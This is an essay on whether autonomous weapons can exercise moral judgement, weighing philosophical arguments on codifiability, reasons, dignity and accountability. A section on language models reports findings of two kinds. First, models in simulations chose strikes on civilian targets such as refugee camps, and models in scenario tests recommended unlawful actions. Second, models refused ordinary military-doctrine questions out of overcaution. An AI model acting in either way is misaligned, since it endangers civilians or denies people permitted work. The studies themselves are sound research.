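Some philosophers argue that no machine can exercise moral judgement, however good its sensors become, because nobody could list every fact that a weapon's rules would have to cover. Critics reply that machines can now learn from examples, or that a weapon doesn't need moral judgement if it attacks only the right targets.

### What judgement adds to a correct answer

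Suppose five people come out of the two houses while an analyst is watching the truck. One parks a tractor next to it. They wave their arms and keep pointing down the road. They seem to be villagers telling the crew to take its rockets somewhere else.

Suppose five villagers are arguing with the armed crew of a truck-mounted launcher about where it is parked. Target profiles and collateral damage tables have no entry for such a quarrel, but it matters to the decision to strike. The truck may be about to leave, so waiting might do little harm. The villagers are standing up to armed men, and killing them would be a terrible way to repay them. A program that counted the people around a launcher might mistake all five for extra crew and raise the threat score.

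A good analyst notices the quarrel, sees why it is relevant, and weighs it against the risk that the crew will fire before they leave. She also doubts the software's label for the newcomers, "launcher crew". If she advises against the strike, she does so for the villagers' sake. Software might also hold its fire, but only because dust on the lens had lowered the score. Its output would be correct, like hers, but nobody would call it good judgement.

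People often fail at this too. Ramos (2026) describes his own failure in *We Shot the Wrong People*, an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the American army's academy. In August 2009, his Ranger platoon was 20 hours into a firefight in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. Intercepted radio messages indicated that enemy fighters were tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they fired at the wrong place and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

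He still argues that people should keep the decision to kill in ground combat. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little else to mistake for a target. But a child crouching by a city street could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers have to work out which from the context. Software only compares pixels with patterns it has learned, so, in his words, "AI computes; it does not judge." He would welcome software that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions, which he thinks might have changed the outcome in 2009.

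His story supports that last suggestion better than it supports his main claim. He needed a reason to doubt a description that all his sources agreed on, and software might have given him one. If the snipers had heard about the intercepts, they may have expected to see the enemy, much as the crew of the Vincennes expected a fighter. The remark about pixels doesn't show that machines cannot judge, since a description of Ramos's own brain, nerve cell by nerve cell, would not mention a child either. Showing that would require an argument that no amount or kind of computing could constitute judgement.

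### The codifiability argument

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser offered such an argument in 2015. It depends on codifiability, which is whether good moral judgement can be fully stated as rules or formulas that settle new cases. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015), a critical blog post, sets out the steps, which amount to this:

- Good moral judgement cannot be stated as a complete set of rules.
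- Machines can only apply rules that someone has stated for them.
- So machines cannot exercise good moral judgement.

Most complaints about autonomous weapons concern faults, such as poor target recognition, that engineers might one day fix. Purves and colleagues wanted an objection that better technology could never remove, and they hoped it wouldn't equally condemn driverless cars. They say that if they are right about morality and machines, their view holds for every future machine.

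The claim about morality draws on the work of other philosophers. John McDowell argued in 1979 that, however subtle a set of moral rules was, cases would "inevitably turn up" in which applying it mechanically seemed wrong. Jonathan Dancy went further and defended moral particularism, the view that moral judgement doesn't depend on general principles at all. One reason for this view is that the same feature can count for an action in one case and against it in another. For example, the fact that a man is helping a wounded fighter counts towards treating him as an enemy if he is reloading the fighter's rifle, but towards sparing him if he is bandaging the fighter's leg.

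For their claim about machines, Purves and colleagues cite Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who spent decades criticising artificial intelligence. Dreyfus held that a computer needs explicit instructions, whereas much of what people know is skill and intuition that they can't put into words. Purves and colleagues don't say exactly what moral judgement requires, but it might be consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust general principles and verdicts on particular cases until they fit together. They think a computer can have none of these.

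Scharre, who described the marines under the cardboard box, gives another example from his service as an Army Ranger in Afghanistan. A girl of about five or six walked around his team's hiding place with some goats, and the soldiers realised she was reporting their position to fighters by radio. He believes the law would have allowed them to shoot her, because it sets no minimum age for taking part in hostilities, but none of them suggested it. In a speech that Pulse reported, he asked how anyone would design a robot to know the difference between what is legal and what is right, or begin to write down the rules beforehand.

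A programmer could add the rule "never shoot a young child". But if fighters strapped a bomb to a child and sent her into a crowded market, some people would want an exception for cases where nothing else could save the crowd. That exception would need its own limits, in case a shout would stop her or the bomb is a toy. McDowell claims that there would always be more exceptions and limits to add.

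### Defenders of moral principles

A defender of principles can reply that examples of Dancy's kind describe the facts too loosely. "Helping a wounded fighter" covers two things. Helping him to fight always counts towards treating the helper as an enemy, and giving him medical care always counts towards sparing the helper. When the description is precise enough, the same feature no longer counts for attacking in one case and against it in another.

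This is a good answer to particularism, but it doesn't show that moral judgement can be codified. W. D. Ross, the best-known defender of a list of basic moral duties, thought that duties such as keeping promises and not harming others always count, but that no formula determines which duty takes priority when they conflict. A person has to study the situation and form a considered opinion. Brad Hooker holds that an act is right if the best set of rules would allow it, but he says that working out whether a rule applies can take imagination and judgement. One can therefore believe in moral principles and still agree with Purves and colleagues that principles alone don't settle new cases.

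Utilitarianism looks more promising for a programmer because it has a single rule, to do whatever has the best expected consequences for everyone, which in principle settles every case. To use it, someone has to predict the consequences and put a value on each, which again requires choosing the coefficient k from the proportionality formula. A utilitarian can choose it by counting every life equally, but many people would reject this because they think it is worse to kill a bystander than to fail to save a soldier. Utilitarianism is therefore a candidate for a complete moral code, but there is little agreement that it is the right one.

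The philosophers Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith made a more ambitious argument against particularism in 2000. People learn words like "cruel" from a limited number of examples and then apply them to acts they have never seen. That would be impossible if cruel acts had nothing in common, so there must be a pattern, which can in principle be stated. A particularist can answer that only someone who already shares human concerns can see the pattern, and that stating it in other terms would take an endless list. Neither side seems able to prove its case. Philosophical Disquisitions finds the particularist claim about morality plausible but too uncertain to persuade everyone to reject these weapons.

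Codifying all of morality may also be unnecessary. *A case for “killer robots”* quotes the philosopher Susanne Burri's reply that a weapon need not be a sophisticated moral thinker, as long as a conscientious commander uses it only where it can recognise conditions sufficient to make an attack permissible. "A missile is about to hit this ship" is close to such a condition, and a short list of rules may cover nearly everything that could happen in the next ten seconds. Burri's reply leaves moral judgement to humans and limits the weapon to places where it will not need any, which would probably rule out using it in the village.

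### Systems that learn from examples

The claim that machines can only apply stated rules fits the ethical governor quite well, because its designers wrote out each prohibition as a formula, but it fits machine learning much less well. As Philosophical Disquisitions points out, the programmer gives a learning system a method for drawing its own lessons from many cases, without giving it any moral principles. The post also mentions emulating a human brain in software, which nobody can do yet.

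Purves and colleagues could reply that a neural network still follows rules, since every step in it is arithmetic. The mathematician Alan Turing, discussing this kind of argument in 1950, distinguished rules of conduct, such as "stop at a red light", from laws of behaviour, which describe how a body or a machine in fact works. Human behaviour may obey a complete set of laws even if nobody can write a complete set of rules of conduct. McDowell and Dancy deny that there is a complete set of rules of conduct. A neural network obeys laws of behaviour, but its arithmetic doesn't have to include a rule of conduct such as "spare the wounded". The codifiability argument fails for learning systems because "rule" means something different in each of its two premises.

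The settings of a trained network are a finite list of numbers. If the network judged every new case well, those numbers would be a complete code for good judgement, although nobody could read it. So anyone who is certain that no such code exists has to predict that the network will judge some cases badly. That prediction may well be right, but people make mistakes too. The dispute is then partly a practical one about how often learning systems fail in new cases, and whether a decent person would have made the same mistakes.

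Training a machine to make these judgements from examples is also difficult, because the examples need correct answers. The experts' disagreement showed that proportionality decisions often lack correct answers, which photographs of tanks have. Recent progress has still led some critics to revisit the question. Schieman, who sees obstacles to machines following the laws of war as rules, returned to the debate because of what language models and self-driving cars had begun to do.

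### Targeting dilemmas for language models

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous amounts of text rather than from rules written for each situation. This makes them a reasonable test of whether moral judgement can be put into a machine. Researchers have recently given them legal and moral problems from war.

The easiest test of a model's moral judgement is whether it refuses a plainly illegal request. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers gave eight models 322 requests designed to elicit violations of the laws of war, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most models refused more than 90 per cent of them, and the best, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, refused more than 98 per cent. The paper calls this ability encouraging but fragile. The experiment also covered only requests that were themselves obviously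 criminal.

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute tested what models do when nobody points out the problem. He ran 90 simulations of an air war, 30 with each of three models. In each simulation, one model played six invented countries for 14 turns. Every turn, each country could choose three actions from a menu of 30, ranging from diplomatic messages to air strikes. Five of the strikes were on military targets, five on civilian ones such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and five on "dual-use" ones such as a bridge or a power station, which are lawful targets in some circumstances.

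| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 67% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | About a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | 17% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Each simulation had 252 actions (six countries taking three in each of 14 turns), so even Llama's civilian strikes were only about 1.4 per cent of its choices. But Llama deliberately chose targets with names like "refugee camp", and two-thirds of its simulations included at least one civilian strike. The models also chose worse targets as the war went on. Drinkall gave every civilian and dual-use target a fixed number of expected deaths, such as 5 for a bridge and 210 for a hospital, based on three real attacks. The average for the chosen targets rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

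GPT-4o appears in both experiments. It refused nearly every openly criminal request but chose to strike civilians in about a third of its simulated wars. The two set-ups differ in many ways, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a model can reject a crime when someone describes it and fail to apply the same standard when choosing from a list of options during a fight. People do this too, which is one reason passing an exam in the law of war is weak evidence of good judgement.

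Drinkall acknowledges the limits of his simulations. Half the actions the models could choose were strikes, which may have encouraged violence. The war was highly simplified, and the death tolls are useful only for comparing models. Only the gap between Llama and Gemini in the number of civilian strikes was clearly larger than chance would explain. He had no human players to compare the models with, so the results can't show that officers would have done better. All three models are now old.

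*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. The scenarios, each annotated by two experts in military law, included human shields, cultural sites and military targets next to protected buildings. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did best, but it still breached the law in 8 per cent of cases where a legal constraint applied and made a lawful recommendation in the other 92 per cent. Llama 3.2 3B, a model small enough to run on modest equipment, made a lawful recommendation in 31 per cent. Models did better when they had to write out their reasoning before answering, and much worse when information was missing or when the researchers compressed them to fit small devices. Li and colleagues conclude that current models aren't ready to act alone in high-stakes combat. The scenarios may contain some factual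 errors, since the researchers used another language model to help reconcile conflicting historical accounts.

A model can also be too cautious. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tests models on American military doctrine and counts every refusal as a failure to tell lawful force from prohibited violence. Some models refused ordinary questions about when a unit may fire, apparently because words such as "engage" and "hostile intent" triggered their safety training. DeepSeek R1 refused questions in nine categories of doctrine, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 rarely refused. Outside war, *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that models refuse to help people get around rules even when the rules are unjust or absurd. In these cases, the models seem to react to the wording of a request or the existence of a rule and pay too little attention to the situation.

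These experiments are evidence against the claim that machines can only apply rules someone has stated for them, at least for legal questions. Nobody wrote rules for Li's 136 scenarios, yet the better models usually found a lawful course of action. The error rates are still high enough to doubt that the models judge well. We can learn very little from these results about whether morality has a complete code, because the scores measure agreement with the people who wrote the answers, and a low score might only mean that a model is weak.

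The tests also leave out much of what the analyst did. Drinkall's menu labelled the refugee camp as such, so his models never had to identify it or treat a report that it was a barracks as doubtful. Li and colleagues come closer to testing this by giving the models contradictory intelligence reports. A harder test would describe the truck, the tractor and the waving villagers without indicating that these details mattered.

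### A weapon that is always right

Purves and colleagues also argue that even if a future weapon passed that test and never attacked a wrong target, it still wouldn't be acting for the right reasons. No record of the weapon's choices could refute this argument.

Purves and colleagues start from two analogies with soldiers. In the first, a racist who longs to kill members of a certain ethnic group enlists when his country goes to war with them for a just cause. He obeys every rule and kills only lawful targets. In the second, a soldier has no feeling for anyone. He follows the rules equally well, but he never sees another person's life as a reason to do or not do anything. Most people would be uneasy about sending either man to war, even though neither breaks the law. Purves and colleagues think this unease reflects a real moral concern, and they connect it with the old requirement in just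 war theory that people should fight with the right intention.

On the theories of action they consider, acting for a reason requires a mental state, such as a belief, a desire, or the attitude of taking a fact to count in favour of an act. They hold that a machine has no such states, so it resembles the soldier without feelings. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, a later paper by Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, develops the related idea that machines cannot understand the value of a human life.

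The text a language model produces cannot settle whether moral judgement can be put into a machine. Drinkall's models wrote out reasoning before choosing targets, and he saved it for later study. But a program could print "I spared them because they were villagers" without having any concern for villagers. Soldiers can lie about their reasons too, but we usually believe they have reasons because they are like us. People disagree about how far that inference extends to machines.

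Purves and colleagues regard their objection as a serious reason against using such weapons, but one that good enough results could outweigh. They also accept the odd consequence that it applies to a clever landmine that recognises and spares civilians, but not to an ordinary landmine. This is because only the clever mine would choose whom to kill, and it would do so without having the right reasons. They would still count it as an improvement in one important way, because it would be better at sparing civilians.

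Several philosophers reject the argument. Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, points out that real soldiers don't always act for good reasons either. He would prefer a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reasons to soldiers who might. This is a strong reply to the example of the racist, since a machine cannot act from hatred. It is weaker against the example of the soldier without feelings, whose fault is that he has no moral reasons at all. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, also considers the argument unsound. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “The Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, challenges the wider assumption that killing is worse when the killer isn't human.

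### Whose reasons count

Like an autonomous weapon, a rifle has no reasons for firing, but we don't think this makes shooting wrong. We ask about the reasons of the person who fires it. Perhaps we should also judge the use of an autonomous weapon by the commander's reasons. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) says that such weapons don't choose their own principles and "inherit their goals from us". MacIntosh (2017) compares deploying a robot with sending out a soldier or a police officer, whom the sender also doesn't directly control.

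The comparison with a soldier partly works against this objection. A commander has reasons for sending out a soldier, but we still care about the soldier's own reasons for choosing whom to shoot, which is why the racist troubles us. The comparison with a rifle avoids this difficulty. Which comparison is better depends on whether the robot or the commander does the killing. In *Robots and respect*, Robert Sparrow, who opposes these weapons, says that the strongest form of his own argument succeeds only if the robot itself does the killing.

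The answer may depend on how much the commander knew. If she saw a launcher in an empty field and sent the weapon to destroy it, her reasons cover the whole attack. If she sent it to patrol a district and destroy any launcher it found, she had a reason for attacking launchers in general, such as protecting a town from rockets, but no view about villagers she didn't know were beside a particular launcher. Her reasons can justify the purpose of the attack, but she couldn't have weighed the reasons against it that arose after she launched the weapon. A weapon that was always right would respond to those reasons by itself, and the only remaining objection would be that no person had them in mind.

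### What matters to the people nearby

Families whose homes might be attacked would probably care more about staying alive than about the attacker's state of mind. Philosophical Disquisitions gives an example of a soldier who has sound moral judgement but is slow and often misreads what is in front of him, so he picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time. A weapon that can't respond to moral reasons picks the wrong one 5 per cent of the time. Over 1,000 attacks, the soldier would pick 200 wrong targets and the weapon 50. It would be hard to justify the 150 extra mistakes to the people harmed by them on the grounds that the soldier meant well.

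The example separates mistakes about the facts, mistakes in carrying out a decision, and mistakes about what is right. Purves and colleagues concede that machines might make fewer mistakes of the first two kinds. Either kind can kill as many people as a bad moral decision. CNA (2018), an American military research organisation, found that misidentification was behind about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. In one case, someone mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men with weapons. A clearer picture might have helped those girls more than greater compassion would have.

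*In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* argues that a robot need only perform better than the average soldier, since moral perfection is too high a standard. It cites a US Army survey from the Iraq war in which troops admitted to war crimes, had seen others that nobody reported, and often didn't know what counted as a war crime. This standard is fair for a weapon that would replace an average soldier acting alone, but one that would replace an analyst, a commander and a lawyer with an hour to decide should have to do better than they would.

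Even if only results matter, a soldier's motives are some evidence of how he will act in situations nobody has tested. The racist soldier behaves well as long as the people he hates happen to be lawful targets. If the army moves him to a town full of civilians from the group he hates, his past record is no guide to what he will do. A soldier who spares civilians because they are civilians is more likely to keep doing so in a new place. A weapon's test record may mislead in the same way, if the weapon attacked the right targets because of some feature that happened to go with them where it was tested.

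The 5 per cent figure is also invented. A real figure would have to include cases where the weapon destroyed a launcher but failed to recognise something like the quarrel beside it. Those mistakes may be the hardest to count, because an army that lists the dead as fighters would record the strike as a success.

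## Whether a machine should be allowed to decide

Even if an autonomous weapon attacked the wrong people no more often than careful soldiers would with the same information, an army would still have to decide whether it may let the weapon choose whom to kill.

If the weapon is only as good as the soldiers, its main benefit is keeping them out of danger. The Blog of the APA appeals to Bradley Strawser's principle of unnecessary risk, which says that commanders should not order people to take avoidable deadly risks. Strawser used it to defend remotely piloted drones in a just war. But a drone's pilot is already safe, so the principle favours an autonomous weapon over a drone only where remote control fails, such as when the enemy jams the radio link. The case for autonomous weapons would be much stronger if they also made civilians safer.

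### Fewer wrongful deaths

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Arkin argues that robots could one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly. Soldiers commit crimes out of fear, anger and revenge, and engineers can build a robot that feels none of these. The table gives his six reasons for optimism and shows whether an army could get the same benefit while a person still made the decision.

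| Advantage of the robot | Could a person still decide? |
|---|---|
| It need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when unsure | Yes, with a remotely piloted weapon |
| It will have better sensors | Yes, if the operator can see the readings |
| It feels no fear or anger | Partly: a distant operator has less to fear but may still be angry |
| It need not ignore data that contradict its expectations, as the crew of the Vincennes did | Partly: software could point out the contradiction |
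| It combines more information, faster | Yes, unless there are only seconds to act |
| It can watch soldiers and report their crimes | Yes, and it needs no weapon to do so |

Only speed, and perhaps freedom from anger, clearly favours handing over the decision.

Arkin relies heavily on a 2006 report from the Surgeon General's office on American troops in Iraq for evidence of how soldiers behave. About 10 per cent said they had mistreated non-combatants by hitting or kicking someone or damaging property unnecessarily. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect, and 17 per cent thought troops should treat them all as insurgents. 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent non-combatant. Angry troops were about twice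 as likely to behave unethically as calm ones.

These figures are grim, and the last one fits Arkin's theory. But most of them describe attitudes, and the question about mistreatment groups breaking a door with kicking a civilian. They don't measure how often soldiers kill unlawfully, which is the rate a robot would have to beat.

Arkin also lists reasons why war crimes persist, including emotions such as revenge and frustration, unclear orders, an enemy who is hard to define, and pressure for a high body count. A robot wouldn't want revenge, but it could receive a vague target profile from officers under pressure to produce results. Removing emotion may also remove some restraint. Arkin cites a study from the Second World War in which only 15 per cent of 400 men fired at the enemy, although 80 per cent had the chance. Historians have since questioned the figure, but if many soldiers are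 reluctant to kill, a robot would not share their reluctance.

In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), Arkin limits the claim to narrow situations in wars between states, with robots working alongside soldiers, and excludes the counterinsurgency campaigns of the time. If robots did prove better than human soldiers in those situations, he thinks there might be a moral duty to use them. He supports a moratorium until they meet international standards.

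Heller argues that critics often compare the machine with a fictional soldier who sees clearly, thinks rationally and keeps his temper. He points to decades of psychological research showing how badly people judge when they are frightened and unsure. He adds that a uniform is often enough to tell a soldier from a civilian, without any insight into the person's mind. To show that machines can recognise clothing as well as people can, he cites a Chinese company's software that sorted photographs of consumer goods into a thousand categories with about 95 per cent accuracy. Sorting such photographs is weak evidence that a machine could recognise a muddy uniform from a drone. Heller also makes the critics' mistake in reverse, because he compares soldiers as they are with an idealised version of what he expects machines to become.

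The philosopher Robert Sparrow objects that doing better than human soldiers is too low a standard for autonomous weapons. An army that wrongly kills two civilians for every ten enemy fighters cannot excuse those deaths because another army wrongly kills three. We expect soldiers never to attack civilians deliberately, because they can choose not to.

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, offer a way to answer him. Nobody can build a bridge that will never collapse, so engineers and regulators agree on how reliable it must be, which Simpson and Müller call its tolerance level. A weapon could have a tolerance level too, even though some of its failures would kill innocent people. Simpson and Müller require that the weapon expose enemy civilians to less risk of wrongful death than an all-human army would, and that the risk be as low as the technology allows.

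Fairness matters as well as the total number of deaths. Simpson and Müller illustrate this with examples from the philosopher James Lenman in which 20 million people each face a small risk of dying.

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Equal reduction | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Offloading | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
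| Unequal reduction | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Simpson and Müller reject offloading, which saves more lives than equal reduction but makes a million people five times less safe than before. Unequal reduction seems acceptable because nobody ends up worse off. They think autonomous weapons could reduce risk in this way, with no risk to the soldiers who stay at home and less risk than before to the enemy's civilians.

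A weapon could lower the average risk to civilians while putting some of them in much greater danger. Suppose soldiers would expose each of 1,000 villagers to a 1 per cent risk of wrongful death, so the expected number of deaths is ten. A weapon reduces the risk to 0.1 per cent for 980 of them but raises it to 20 per cent for the other 20, who are rescue workers, because it mistakes them for fighters. The expected number of deaths falls to about five, but the rescue workers' risk is 20 times what it would be with soldiers. By Simpson and Müller's own standard, this would be offloading. Unlike soldiers, who make different mistakes from one another, a thousand copies of the same program may all make the same one.

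### What evidence would establish the comparison

A fair comparison would give people and machines the same missions, sensors and time. The people should also have software to help them, since a soldier with software is a better alternative to an autonomous weapon than a soldier without it. Independent investigators would then have to find out who died and whether each attack was justified.

A trial comparing a weapon with soldiers would need many cases. If soldiers attack wrongly once in every 100 attacks, the weapon would have to make about 300 attacks without a mistake to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its error rate was lower. Even then, a weapon no better than the soldiers would have about a one in 20 chance of passing. The result would apply only to similar places and enemies, so a trial is easier to imagine for weapons used against submarines than for weapons used in villages,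 where conditions vary more.

As with casualty allowances, the total number of civilians killed depends on the number of attacks. Machines that killed half as many civilians per attack would still kill more overall if they made three times as many attacks. A related objection, which Heller considers the most persuasive one against autonomous weapons, is that wars with fewer casualties are easier for democracies to start. He replies that most weapons developed in the past century have had the same effect. This is true, but people would still die in the extra wars.

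Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, adapt a method from climate science for assessing risk, based on the hazard, who is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are, and what protects them. This would include harms that a count of deaths leaves out, such as children who stop going to school because drones are overhead. They want everyone concerned to settle the acceptable level through discussion, but admit that it is hard to say who that includes. For example, the people in the two houses beside the truck would bear the risk but don't vote in the attacker's elections.

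### Dignity and respect

Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on unlawful killings, thought that a machine would wrong the people it killed even if it chose them more accurately than a human. He held that killing is so grave that a human must make a new decision each time. In his view, a machine, "bloodless and without morality or mortality", cannot give that decision the weight it deserves, so letting it decide treats a person as an object. He also objected that the target has nobody to ask for mercy. Peter Asaro, another early critic, argued in 2012 that the rights to life and due process require a person to judge whether each killing is legitimate, and that nobody may delegate this authority to a machine.

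The usual objection is that killing people with shells and mines is no more respectful. Heller points out that the crew of a bomber at 25,000 feet don't see the people below as individuals, and that artillery crews sometimes fire across an area without aiming at anyone in particular. Since the 1960s, navies have used a torpedo that seeks out whatever submarine is within its range. Heller also doubts that victims would care, since someone killed from a distance cannot tell whether a person or a program chose her. According to the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh, a human killer might even be worse, because the victim would know that the killer could have taken pity and didn't.

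One reply is that the older weapons may be disrespectful too. Sparrow notes that many people are uneasy about landmines and anonymous long-range killing, so comparing robots with artillery might only make them think less of artillery. Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, add that a drone and an autonomous weapon may fire the same missile and leave the same burnt bodies, but the disrespect lies in how the target was chosen. They think people should not be at the mercy of a system that cannot weigh their moral worth.

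In 2016 Sparrow gave a different explanation of why it is wrong to let a robot kill. He accepted that a commander who launches a robot might be using it as a tool, in which case there would be a human relationship between her and the people it kills. But what counts as respect depends partly on shared understandings. Mutilating a dead soldier causes him no pain, yet it is a war crime because it expresses contempt. Sparrow thinks that sending a robot to kill someone expresses contempt in a similar way, and he takes public revulsion at the idea as evidence.

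The weakness of this explanation is that revulsion can fade. Pope Innocent II banned the crossbow in 1139, but few people now find it more shocking than a rifle. If people got used to killer robots, Sparrow would have to say either that using them had become respectful or that something besides convention made their use wrong. Ethik und Militär's *Is There a Right to Use Military Force Below the Threshold* makes the more basic objection that the appeal to dignity is "perhaps more rhetorical than substantial" until someone defines dignity.

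Burgoon also compares autonomous weapons to the algorithms that hospitals already use to help decide who gets a donated organ. Patients who don't get one may die, but the hospital is trying to save as many as it can, whereas the weapon's purpose is to kill the person it selects. Someone can therefore accept the algorithms and consistently reject the weapon.

Dignity is a fair reason to prefer a person to a machine if both would kill exactly the same people, but it is much harder to defend as a reason to accept more deaths. As Heller says, the view that dignity comes first regardless of the consequences cannot be refuted, but few critics go that far. Sparrow himself grants that the case for the weapons would be strong if they saved many civilian lives. The dignity argument also does not apply when the target is an incoming missile rather than a person.

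### Who answers for a wrongful death

In 2007 Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. If a pilot did this, prosecutors would charge him with a war crime. Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for the aircraft's attack. The designers built it to learn and act in ways they could not predict. The commander gave no order to attack people who were surrendering. The aircraft itself cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. He concluded that such weapons are impermissible, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for wrongful deaths.

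Sparrow compared these weapons with child soldiers, who understand too little to be fully responsible for what they do but too much to be mere tools. Simpson and Müller think the comparison undermines his argument. Joseph Kony's rebel army abducted children in central Africa and made them fight. Nobody doubts that Kony and his lieutenants are responsible for the killings those children committed. Likewise, someone who lends a car to a learner and lets him drive alone is negligent. If commanders know that a weapon acts unpredictably and use it anyway, the unpredictability is a reason to blame them.

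They would divide responsibility much as it is divided for a bridge. Engineers would answer for building the weapon to the agreed tolerance level, commanders for using it only in the conditions it was tested for, and public authorities for setting and enforcing the rules. Arkin likewise holds that a human, whether a scientist, a politician or a soldier, must always bear responsibility.

This leaves some deaths for which nobody is to blame. If the weapon is allowed to attack one non-combatant for every 100 combatants, and everyone has done their job, that non-combatant's death is like the collapse of a sound bridge in a flood that comes once in 300 years. Simpson and Müller accept this, but point out that a company may owe compensation to people harmed by a useful drug even if it was right to sell it. A state could likewise owe compensation to a bereaved family.

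But a single death would not show whether the weapon was within its limit. Similarly, one patient who hallucinates after taking a malaria drug doesn't prove that the drug is unsafe, because its safety depends on how many other patients hallucinate too. A family whose father was killed by the weapon could find out whether anyone was to blame only if the army had also investigated its other strikes, and armies often haven't. Each of the many people involved could also blame someone else.

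Human decisions can also leave nobody to blame. Admiral Crowe, for example, found nobody aboard the Vincennes culpable. Heller concludes that critics greatly exaggerate the accountability gap, and sees no significant difference between soldiers and autonomous weapons when it comes to criminal responsibility. Leveringhaus, a political philosopher, surveyed several of the standard objections and found that some do not distinguish autonomous weapons from established ones.

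If an army made every commander sign for whatever her weapon does, it would close the responsibility gap only formally. Sparrow's argument is about fairness, and it would be unfair to imprison a commander for a fault that no one could have foreseen. Making the state pay compensation is fairer because it is not a punishment, but it probably deters carelessness less than the threat of prison. Sparrow's argument is therefore a good reason to require records, investigations and compensation. It is a less convincing reason for a ban, unless armies refuse to provide these.

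### Systematic killing

Renic and Schwarz worry less about any single attack than about how systematic killing affects the organisation that does it. Arkin hopes autonomous weapons will prevent crimes of passion. Renic and Schwarz reply that some of the worst killing in history was calm and orderly, and that autonomous weapons would encourage killing of this kind.

Renic and Schwarz argue that when a system uses data to sort people into categories, it loses the differences between them that might have spared someone. They argue that the people who run the system change too, drawing on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who studied massacres in the 1970s and described how ordinary people lose their inhibitions against killing. These people feel that an authority has approved the killing, their work becomes a series of small tasks that never require them to ask whether it is right, and they stop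 seeing the victims as human. With autonomous weapons, the authority might be the machine, because operators who don't fully understand it tend to assume its decisions are better than their own.

Renic and Schwarz take their main examples from American warfare. In Vietnam, the US army measured success by the number of enemies killed, and a medic recalled that this gave soldiers an incentive to kill. Later, the government first justified drone strikes as attacks on confirmed terrorists at the highest level, but standards slipped as the strikes became routine. One intelligence source said that analysts called a target a "selector" and stopped using his name. Barack Obama said of the drone programme that "it starts giving you the illusion that it is not war". They also discuss Nazi camps and colonial wars, but say that they do not consider autonomous weapons morally equivalent to genocide.

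People made the decisions in the American examples, which suggests that Renic and Schwarz are describing a practice rather than a technology. An army could count bodies without software, and it could use autonomous weapons only against warships, without sorting people into categories. Renic and Schwarz concede that the problem isn't specific to one technology, but argue that autonomous weapons make it worse because they have to turn people into data to find them, and act so fast that people have fewer chances to hesitate.

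Renic and Schwarz's claim is plausible, but they argue from historical likeness and don't measure the effect. Researchers could test it by checking whether armies lower their thresholds, widen their definition of an enemy or shorten their reviews after they automate. The officers who described Lavender reported such changes. People still approved the strikes, which supports Renic and Schwarz's view of systems but also means that human approval doesn't solve the problem.

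Some of the evidence used to defend autonomous weapons also supports the case against them. Heller quotes a drone pilot who called remote combat "like a video game", to show that human killers don't always feel the gravity of what they do. Arkin worries about "numbed killing" at long range. If distance and routine already dull people's sense of what they are doing, giving the last decision to a machine seems unlikely to restore it.

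### Whether to write moral rules into the weapon

Even someone who accepts autonomous weapons may doubt that it is wise to give them moral rules. The case in favour is that a veto like the ethical governor's can only block attacks, so even a weak one does no harm in itself, and it is an improvement if it stops a robot from firing at a hospital.

The case against the veto rule is that an army may plan more attacks once its weapons have it. Suppose an army plans 100 attacks, ten of them wrongful, and a veto stops eight of the ten, leaving two. If the veto reassures the army so much that it plans 600 similar attacks, 12 wrongful ones will get through, more than the ten there would have been without a veto. A veto that catches four-fifths of wrongful attacks lets more of them through overall if it leads to more than five times as many planned attacks. If it catches only half, doubling the number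 of planned attacks cancels the benefit.

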